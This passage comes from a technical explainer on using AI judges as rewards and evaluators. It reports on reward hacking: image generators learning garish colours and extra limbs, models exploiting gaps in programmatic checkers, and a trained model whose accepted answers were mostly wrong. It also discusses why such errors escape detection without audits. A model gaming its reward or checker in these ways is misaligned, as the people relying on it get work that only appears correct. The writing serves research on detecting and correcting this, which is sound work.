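On Scale-RAE, simple outside scoring of one image in sixteen led to a gain of 4.9 points instead of a loss of 4.6. Scoring at several noise levels added another 4.1 points, and the alarm and corrections added 1.7. The full method took 2.9 seconds per training step, compared with 10.4 when Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored every image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a small, fairly old judge, so the comparison doesn't show that the method would beat a strong current one.

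When the three outside scorers supplied the whole reward, their own ratings rose about four times as much as with the full method, but GenEval improved by only 2 points. The scorers predict which images people like, and training on them alone apparently raised their ratings more than it improved the match between images and prompts.

### Garish colours and extra limbs

Separate reward models cause similar problems. In January 2026, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro with several rewards and compared the images:

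| Reward | What it measures | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Predicted human preference | Oversaturated colours, less accurate objects and positions |
| Grounding DINO | Whether a detector finds the requested objects | Simple scenes centred on the object, less variety and realism |
| ORM, a fine-tuned VLM | Whether the image matches the prompt | Similar to Grounding DINO |
| HPS plus Grounding DINO | Both | More balanced scores, but still oversaturated |

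All four also produced distorted objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one clean and one with visible artefacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, about the same as guessing. ORM gave both images the same score in 149 pairs and scored the clean one higher in 39. It did not generally favour distorted images, but a reward that scores both alike does not discourage distortion during training.

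Hong and colleagues' remedy is a second reward called ArtifactReward. Its score is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. They used about 200 labelled images to refine the wording of the question automatically, without training the model. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 80% of the pairs.

They then evaluated the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark where GPT-4o rates images. These are results for the smaller version of Janus-Pro, on a scale from 0 to 1:

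| Training reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 |
| ORM and ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.560 | 0.510 |

ArtifactReward mainly improved realism. With HPS it also lowered the aesthetic score, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

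Even the flawed rewards improved this small generator on all three measures. The larger version started from higher scores, and training it on HPS alone reduced consistency from 0.434 to 0.416 and realism from 0.547 to 0.475, while its aesthetic score rose.

These ratings come from a VLM and may miss some artefacts, since Sani and colleagues found that another VLM penalised visual defects too little. ArtifactReward, also a VLM judge, ranked about one pair in five wrongly. With longer training, the model could learn to produce artefacts that ArtifactReward misses.

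### Checking the pixels with a program

Another option is to train on instructions that an ordinary program can check. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, did this in September with coloured shapes. Their software first lays out a scene, then lists statements that are true of it and turns some of them into a prompt. This guarantees that the instructions don't contradict each other. A program then checks the generated image in three steps:

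1. It finds connected regions of each colour, using fixed limits on hue and contrast.
2. It classifies each region as a circle, square or triangle from its outline.
3. It compares the shapes' number, position, size and contact with the instruction.

The 46 types of requirement include exact counts, twice as many of one object as another, objects in the same row, and each shape of one kind inside its own shape of another kind. During training, an image that comes close to meeting a requirement gets partial credit.

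Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 100,000 easy tasks. The share of test tasks on which it met every requirement rose from 2.8% to 28.3%. Training on tasks as hard as the test tasks raised that share to 46.6%.

Some of the improvement carried over to ordinary prompts. After the easy training, the GenEval score rose from 61.6% to 72.9%, mainly because positioning and counting improved. On 160 natural prompts, people preferred the trained generator's images 71.6% of the time. Accuracy at rendering text also rose, from 47.6% to 58.7%, although the training scenes contained no text, so the generator seems to have learned more than the skills checked in training.

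The checks cover only eight colours, three flat shapes and plain backgrounds. They can't test whether a cat is looking out of a window or a hand has too many fingers. Training on these checks alone also affected the generator's style. It drew a vase as a flat shape without shading, and two of the automatic measures of visual appeal fell slightly.

Training on the shapes raised the GenEval 2 score only from 23.7% to 26.8%, while training on GenEval 2's own reward raised it to 45.4%. Combining the two rewards raised it to 47.8% and brought back the shading. On the natural prompts, people preferred the images from combined training to those from the GenEval 2 reward alone 58.6% of the time. Pixel checks are therefore more useful as an addition to a learned judge than as a replacement.

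A fixed program can also be wrong. One image contained a circle that faded from purple to pink, and the checker classified the purple part as a triangle. The rule for "left of" compares the average positions of two groups, so three red circles can pass as left of two blue squares even if one circle is on the right. A model could learn to exploit a gap like this during training, but a programmer can at least read the rule and correct it.

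### When a noisy reward still improves quality

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when a judge's errors are random. If an accepted output earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the average reward for correct outputs exceeds that for wrong ones by exactly Youden's J. In their simplified model, the share *p* of wrong outputs changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

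where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. The other terms are positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. When J is above zero, wrong outputs become rarer, and a lower J mostly slows this down. When J is below zero, they become more common. Rad and colleagues observed the same switch at zero when they trained a small language model to write code.

To measure the effect of random errors, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a language model to write code and inverted all the test results for randomly chosen groups of attempts. Inverting 30% of groups, which corresponds to a J of 0.4, lowered the final score by only about 2 points from the 89% reached with correct results. Inverting 40% lowered it substantially. The structure of the errors also mattered, since inverting 10% of whole groups had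 almost no effect, while inverting 10% of individual test results lowered the score by about 3 points.

A real judge's errors can be worse than random ones. When Plesner and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter language model to predict the test results, the trained model's score peaked at 87%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score rose from 49% to 70% and then fell to 65%, while the reward from the judge kept rising. They ran each judge only once, and the two judges differed in more than their error rates.

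The suitcase example shows why random errors are a special case. At the start, the judge rejects 29 of every 30 wrong images, so its J is about 0.92. Training would steadily make the generator more accurate if the judge's errors were random, but the only wrong images it accepts show the suitcase in front of the dog, and training makes those more common. Once all the wrong images are of that kind, failure recall is zero and J is −0.05, although the judge hasn't changed. Rad and colleagues note that error rates can drift during training, so a positive J measured beforehand doesn't guarantee success.

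### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied a judge that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of outputs it accepts and *q* the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, so the share of correct outputs is *a*(1 − *q*). While acceptance is rising, correctness falls whenever

*a* · d*q*/d*t* > (1 − *q*) · d*a*/d*t*

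The left side is the correctness lost as errors make up a larger share of the accepted outputs, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 90% while *q* rises from 30% to 60%, correctness falls from 42% to 36%.

Two things drive *q* up. First, accepted errors that are already common receive more of the reward, so training reinforces them more. Second, an update that favours correct outputs over rejected ones can favour accepted errors even more strongly. In one set of simulations, correctness rose when *q* began at 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%.

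Moya and colleagues also proved that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone. The judge rewards them the same as correct outputs, so a complete log of outputs, rewards and updates would look the same whether or not the accepted outputs were correct. For the same reason, no automatic correction based only on that log can guarantee fewer accepted errors without sacrificing correct outputs. This assumes that nobody knows anything about correctness beyond the judge's verdicts. Audits, which are independent checks of some outputs, supply the missing information.

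To test audits, Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules. The judge checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After ordinary training, the judge accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then changed the training to reduce errors found by audits, in a way designed not to slow the rise in acceptance. The share of correct answers reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

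This was an easy case for audits, because the prompt pointed to one obvious error and the audit labels were always right. Their proof also requires the audits to cover all the accepted errors, so only experiments support the result with a quarter audited. Chen and Pan's outside scorers play a similar role for images, but their scores can be wrong, and they help only where their mistakes differ from the judge's.

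Audits are most needed when a judge repeatedly accepts the same kind of failure, as VLM judges often do. Such errors don't always ruin a training run, and RoboReward's imperfect scores still improved a real robot. But an audit before training can easily miss them. In the suitcase example, only about 1.5% of the accepted images are wrong at first, so a check of 50 accepted images would find no errors almost half the time. The error would become more common during training, so a later check is more likely to find it.

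## Checking a judge against human labels and correcting the rates it reports

When a judge passes 60% of an agent's runs, the figure combines the agent's successes with the judge's mistakes. Separating them requires human labels. The check has five steps:

1. Decide what the verdicts are for, and settle the judge's prompt and evidence.
2. Draw a random sample from the outputs the judge will score.
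3. Have people label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts.
4. Calculate success recall and failure recall, each with an interval.
5. Repeat the calculation for subgroups, such as each agent, each kind of task, and long and short runs.

The purpose comes first because it determines what to measure. For example, comparing two agents requires evidence that the judge treats both alike. The prompt has to be final before the check because changing it can change both recalls, as happened with GPT-5.4 in the GridWM-Judge tests. Anyone who uses labels to improve the prompt needs new ones for the final check, since the prompt may be overfitted to the old ones.

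### Labelling the outputs the judge will see

A judge can do well on a test and badly in use if the test contains different kinds of failure from those it meets in use. Weng and Huang (2026) measured this with 400 videos in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*. A model saw a video and two statements about it, and had to choose the true one. Some false statements denied the whole event, while others kept the event but changed a detail. For one video, the true statement was that some jars are partly hidden when a phone first appears. One false version said that the phone never appears, and another said that the jars are fully visible when it does.

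The comparison covered four open models, each answering directly or after written reasoning. Selecting the best of these eight options by score on denied events always picked InternVL3.5-38B answering directly, which scored 54.1% on changed details, where guessing gives 50%. Selecting by score on changed details always picked Qwen3-VL-32B, which scored 63.0% on them, 8.9 points higher. InternVL's performance on denied events depended little on the video, since it scored 86.5% with the video and 74.6% without it.

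Choosing the wrong judge also reduced the benefit of selection. Another model wrote five answers to each question, and a judge picked one. The first answer was right 44% of the time, the one InternVL picked about 48%, and the one Qwen picked about 53%. Among 100 wrong answers that people examined, 73 changed a detail and only 3 denied the event, so the test on denied events had measured a rare error. These were answers about videos, not attempts at a task, but RoboReward's artificial failures may also differ from the failures that occur in practice.

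The judge's settings have to suit its intended use too. Having Qwen write out its reasoning raised its score from 9% to 100% on matched pairs of simple animations that showed every event, but lowered its accuracy on denied events in ordinary videos by 23.5 points.

Leaving out disputed runs, as Sun and colleagues did for OSReward, can also make a judge look better than it is. That makes sense for a benchmark that needs reliable labels, but a judge in use will still have to score those runs.

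A random sample may contain few of the cases that reveal the most about a judge. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) studies models that answer questions about blank or unrelated images as if they had been shown the right image. People labelled 420 responses for the study, including extra cases where the judges disagreed. They found this fault in 39.4% of the original model's responses, a judge that saw the images found it in 44.8%, and a judge that read only the text found it in 74.1%.

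When people label a larger share of the rejected outputs than of the accepted ones, the labels need to be weighted. Suppose a judge accepts 900 of 1,000 outputs, and people label 50 accepted and 50 rejected ones. They find 5 failures among the accepted outputs and 45 among the rejected. Without weights, failure recall (the share of failures that the judge rejects) is 45 out of 50, or 90%. But each labeled accepted output represents 18 outputs, and each labeled rejected one represents only 2. With those weights, the judge accepted about 90 failures and rejected about 90, so failure recall is about 50%.

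### Labels from people who haven't seen the verdict

People may change their minds when they see a judge's reasons, as annotators did in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. *RITE* (2026), which tests shopping agents whose tools return wrong information without warning, reports people's agreement with its automatic labels separately before and after they saw the reasons. Three people labelled each of 100 runs, and the software locked their answers before showing them the automatic labels and the reasons for them. The main validation uses only the locked answers. After seeing the labels and reasons, participants agreed with 84% of the automatic verdicts on the result, but *RITE* treats that figure as secondary because the explanations may have influenced them.

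### How many failures are enough

A sample of 100 runs sounds adequate, but it may contain few failures. Suppose people find 80 successes and 20 failures, and the judge accepts 78 of the successes and rejects 16 of the failures. These are the recalls with 95% intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, which works better in small samples than the usual plus-or-minus formula:

| | Labelled runs | Estimate | 95% interval |
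|---|---|---|---|
| Success recall | 80 | 97.5% | 91% to 99% |
| Failure recall | 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |

The judge might miss anywhere from one failure in twelve to two in five. With 200 labelled failures and the same recall, the interval around it would be 74% to 85%.

A judge's agreement with people can differ greatly between subgroups, though each subgroup has even fewer labels. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, people relabelled 75 runs and agreed with a panel of text judges on 68. All seven disagreements were among the 45 runs by the two weaker groups of agents, and none were among the 30 runs by the two stronger groups. If disagreement were equally likely on every run, this would happen only about 2% of the time. The panel therefore probably does agree with people less often on weaker agents' runs, which the overall agreement of 91% doesn't show, but groups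 of 13 to 23 runs are too small to measure the difference precisely.

### From the reported pass rate to the true one

With both recalls, one can work back from the judge's pass rate to the agent's success rate. Let *p*, *s* and *f* again be the true success rate, the success recall and the failure recall. The share of runs the judge accepts is then

*a* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) = *p*(*s* + *f* − 1) + (1 − *f*)

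Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*a* + *f* − 1) / (*s* + *f* − 1)

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Its denominator is Youden's J. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends the estimator for model judges.

Take the 60% pass rate, and suppose the judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the recalls that Sun and colleagues measured on OSReward:

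| Source of the recalls | *s* | *f* | Calculation | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 0.975 | 0.803 | 0.403 / 0.778 | 52% |
| Hard set | 0.907 | 0.455 | 0.055 / 0.362 | 15% |

The judge, its prompt and the 60% are the same in both rows, but changing the calibration set moves the agent's estimated success rate from one half to one in seven. Neither set is likely to match another team's runs, so the labels should come from the outputs being evaluated.

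The formula also shows when the recalls can't be right. With the hard-set recalls, the judge would accept 54.5% of runs from an agent that always fails and 90.7% from one that always succeeds, so a pass rate of 50% would imply a negative success rate. Sampling error can put the pass rate slightly outside this range, but a pass rate far outside it means the recalls don't apply to these runs.

Lee and colleagues show that a judge's raw pass rate overstates an agent's success when the true success rate is below a certain point and understates it when the true rate is above that point. Based on the full-set recalls, the judge passes 0.197 of failures and fails 0.025 of successes, so the dividing point is 0.197 / (0.197 + 0.025), or about 89%. GenEval underrated the newest image generators partly because their true success rates were above its dividing point.

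The corrected rate needs an interval that reflects the limited number of labels. If the judge scores *n* runs, and people have labelled *m*₁ successes and *m*₀ failures, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / J²

With 1,000 judged runs and the 100 labelled ones above, Lee and colleagues' interval, which includes a small-sample adjustment, is about 35% to 60%. Judging a million runs would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 labelled failures.

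Labelling 70 failures and 30 successes instead would make the interval about a third narrower. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to choose the best split. But nobody knows which runs failed until someone labels them. Labelling more of the runs the judge rejected finds more failures, but the sample then needs weights, which can reduce the gain.

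### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's average error without using the recalls. Suppose people label 100 outputs drawn at random. They pass 50 and the judge passes 62 of the same outputs, so the judge's rate is 12 points too high. If it passes 60% of the remaining outputs, the corrected rate is 60 − 12 = 48%.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human pass rate on the labelled outputs and uses the judge only to adjust it:

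50% + λ(60% − 62%)

With λ = 1 this gives the same 48%, and with λ = 0 it leaves out the judge's verdicts. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a judge whose verdicts carry little information gets little weight.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction, provided the labelled outputs are a random part of those being judged. The formulas from the two papers give the following standard errors, in percentage points, for 100 random labels, 1,000 other judged outputs and a true success rate of 50%:

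| Judge's recalls | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set (J = 0.778) | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Hard set (J = 0.362) | 5.0 | 11.9 | 4.6 |

With the full-set recalls, adding the judge through PPI++ improves the estimate about as much as labelling another 130 outputs would. With the hard-set recalls, the gain is equivalent to only about 18 more labels, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate is much less precise than one using the human labels alone.

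PPI++ is therefore the better choice when people can label a random sample of the same system's outputs. The Rogan-Gladen correction is useful when the labels come from elsewhere. For example, suppose the labelled agent succeeds 50% of the time and a new agent 20%, and the judge's recalls for both agents equal its full-set recalls. The judge passes 58.6% of the labelled agent's runs and 35.3% of the new agent's. Subtracting the labelled agent's 8.6-point error from the new agent's pass rate gives 26.7%, whereas Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 20%. But Rogan-Gladen works here only if the judge's recalls are the same for both agents.

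### One set of labels for two systems

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested in May what happens when they aren't. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice exam questions. A judge read each model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct choice. The answer key supplied the true accuracies. These are the differences between the models in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. A positive number means that Gemma did better:

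| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen's labels for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| PPI++, with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | −0.9 |

Gemma was better than Qwen at biology, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of −49 to −19. The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. With shared recalls, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, so the correction can't change which model comes out ahead. The raw verdicts already favoured the wrong model, and dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 made the error more than twice as large.

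Using separate labels for each model avoided the confident mistake, but Gemma's J was only 0.09, so its own Rogan-Gladen correction was almost useless, and the interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53. PPI++ put the right model ahead with the same total number of labels as the shared correction, but it overestimated the difference. The true value was just below its interval of +6 to +24.

These judges read only text, but the same algebra works for visual judges because it uses only verdicts and labels. A visual judge's error rates can also vary between agents. In Andrade and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a failure recall of 63% for two weaker web agents and 47% for a stronger one. Suppose its success recall was 90% for all three. The stronger agent succeeded on 47% of tasks, so the judge would accept about 70% of its runs. Correcting that figure with the weaker agents' recalls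 gives an estimated success rate of 63%, 16 points too high.

Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each system and reporting both values and their difference, with intervals. When J is low or the difference is large, the right response is to make a weaker claim, not to look for the estimator that gives the preferred answer. Both warning signs were present in biology but neither was in mathematics, where J was 0.40 and 0.52 and the interval for the difference included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma behind there, with an interval of −16 to −3, although the models were practically equal. An interval for the difference in J that includes zero is therefore not enough to justify sharing labels, especially when the systems are close.

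### Whether confidence shows which verdicts to check

Corrected rates describe a whole set of outputs, but someone who acts on individual verdicts needs to know which ones to doubt. If a judge's confidence were reliable, people could check only its low-confidence verdicts.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *CUAAudit*, asked five VLMs whether computer-use tasks were done and how confident they were. Each saw the task and the final screenshot. The Brier score measures the quality of the confidence. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of success and the result, counted as 1 or 0. A judge that always says 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. The table gives accuracy, with the Brier score in brackets:

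| Judge | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% (0.058) | 71% (0.091) | 77% (0.074) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% (0.063) | 75% (0.099) | 79% (0.081) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% (0.105) | 68% (0.167) | 73% (0.141) |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85% (0.097) | 69% (0.142) | 72% (0.118) |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82% (0.112) | 66% (0.159) | 68% (0.134) |

Accuracy and confidence don't always go together. Qwen2-VL was more accurate than InternVL on OSWorld, but its confidence was less reliable.

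GPT-4o's Brier score of 0.091 on the Windows tasks looks almost too good, given that it was wrong on 29% of them. If it answered "done" whenever its stated probability was above 50%, each error added at least 0.25 to the total before averaging, so errors alone account for at least 0.073 of the score. Its confidence in its wrong verdicts would then typically have been no more than about 56%, and people could find nearly all of its errors by checking the verdicts it was unsure about. That is hard to reconcile with Andrade and colleagues' study, where most confidence ratings were at the very top of the scale. A different cut-off, or verdicts that didn't follow from the stated probabilities, could also explain the scores. The reference labels came from the benchmarks' scripts, which also make mistakes. Sumyk and Kosovan didn't test a rule for sending cases to people.

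The probability a model internally assigns to its chosen score can be far too high. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, had three VLMs rate answers about images from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its chosen score a probability above 99% in 83% of cases, but matched the human score only 32% of the time.

Conformal prediction uses human labels to turn each of a judge's scores into a range. It measures how far the judge's scores are from the human scores on labelled examples, then makes the ranges wide enough to contain the human score about 90% of the time. Gemini's ranges had an average width of 2.85 points, out of a maximum width of 4, so a score of 4 often ruled out very little. For another judge, LLaVA-Critic, the average width varied from 2.08 for questions about aesthetics to 3.50 for infographics.

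Some of that width comes from the human labels, since only one person scored each answer. On image captions with scores from several people, the same method gave LLaVA-Critic ranges 4.5 times narrower. Despite its extreme probabilities, Gemini had the narrowest ranges of the three judges, because the small probabilities it gave to the other scores still carried some information. Raw confidence may therefore be useful after calibration even when it is misleading on its own.

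A system that refers some cases to people needs a cut-off for deciding which ones. It can try several cut-offs on labelled examples and choose the one that keeps the most verdicts while holding their error rate below a target. It needs enough labels to show that the target is met. Even if the judge makes no errors on the labelled verdicts above a cut-off, there must be 59 of those verdicts to be 95% sure that its error rate there is below 5%, and trying several cut-offs requires more.

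*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses bounds of this kind for text judges. When the judge is uncertain, the system evaluates the case a second way, and if it is still uncertain, it gives no verdict. The error rate among the verdicts it gave was at or below the target in every configuration tested. The method needs access to the model's internal probabilities, and any such guarantee depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones.

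Visual judges may not have a useful confidence cut-off. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) reused Kumar and colleagues' data to test six rules, combining three confidence measures with two cut-offs each. In every split of the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* data, there was an error target that none of the rules could meet while keeping enough verdicts. Referring uncertain verdicts to people can still reduce errors, but people should also check a random sample of the confident verdicts, because the judge's confident mistakes will otherwise go undetected.

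### Agreement among judges

Disagreement between judges is another way to find doubtful cases. In *CUAAudit*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed less on Windows tasks (kappa 0.66) than on macOS tasks (0.76), and both were also less accurate on Windows. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest that disagreement may mean the final screenshot doesn't show whether the task is done. A person reviewing such a case may therefore need the full recording.

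Agreement is much weaker evidence that a verdict is right, since judges often share errors, as in OSReward. They can also agree with each other while using a different standard from people. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, compared 60 pairs of generated images. Three people and three VLMs decided which image more strongly expressed a cultural value, such as equality over hierarchy, or whether the two were about the same:

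| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| VLMs with each other | 74% | 0.55 |
| People with each other | 54% | 0.30 |
| Majority of VLMs with majority of people | 38% | 0.15 |

The VLMs would have seemed more reliable than the people if judged only by how much they agreed with each other. Most of the disagreement between the VLMs and the people was over ties. The human majority rated the two images about the same in 30 pairs, compared with 5 for the VLM majority. In the other 30 pairs, where most people picked one of the images, most of the VLMs agreed with them 22 times.

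Low agreement among people limits how well any judge could do, but it doesn't fully explain the 0.15, because the best single VLM reached 0.30 with the same human majority. Taking a vote lost the best judge's advantage. These figures are rough because they come from only 60 pairs.

A kappa of 0.30 among people also suggests that the question needs changing before anyone tries to improve the judge. Lyu and colleagues' main results use a simpler question, whether an image shows any evidence of a given value. The VLMs' majority answer to that question agreed with the people's majority answer at a kappa of 0.65, and people agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62.
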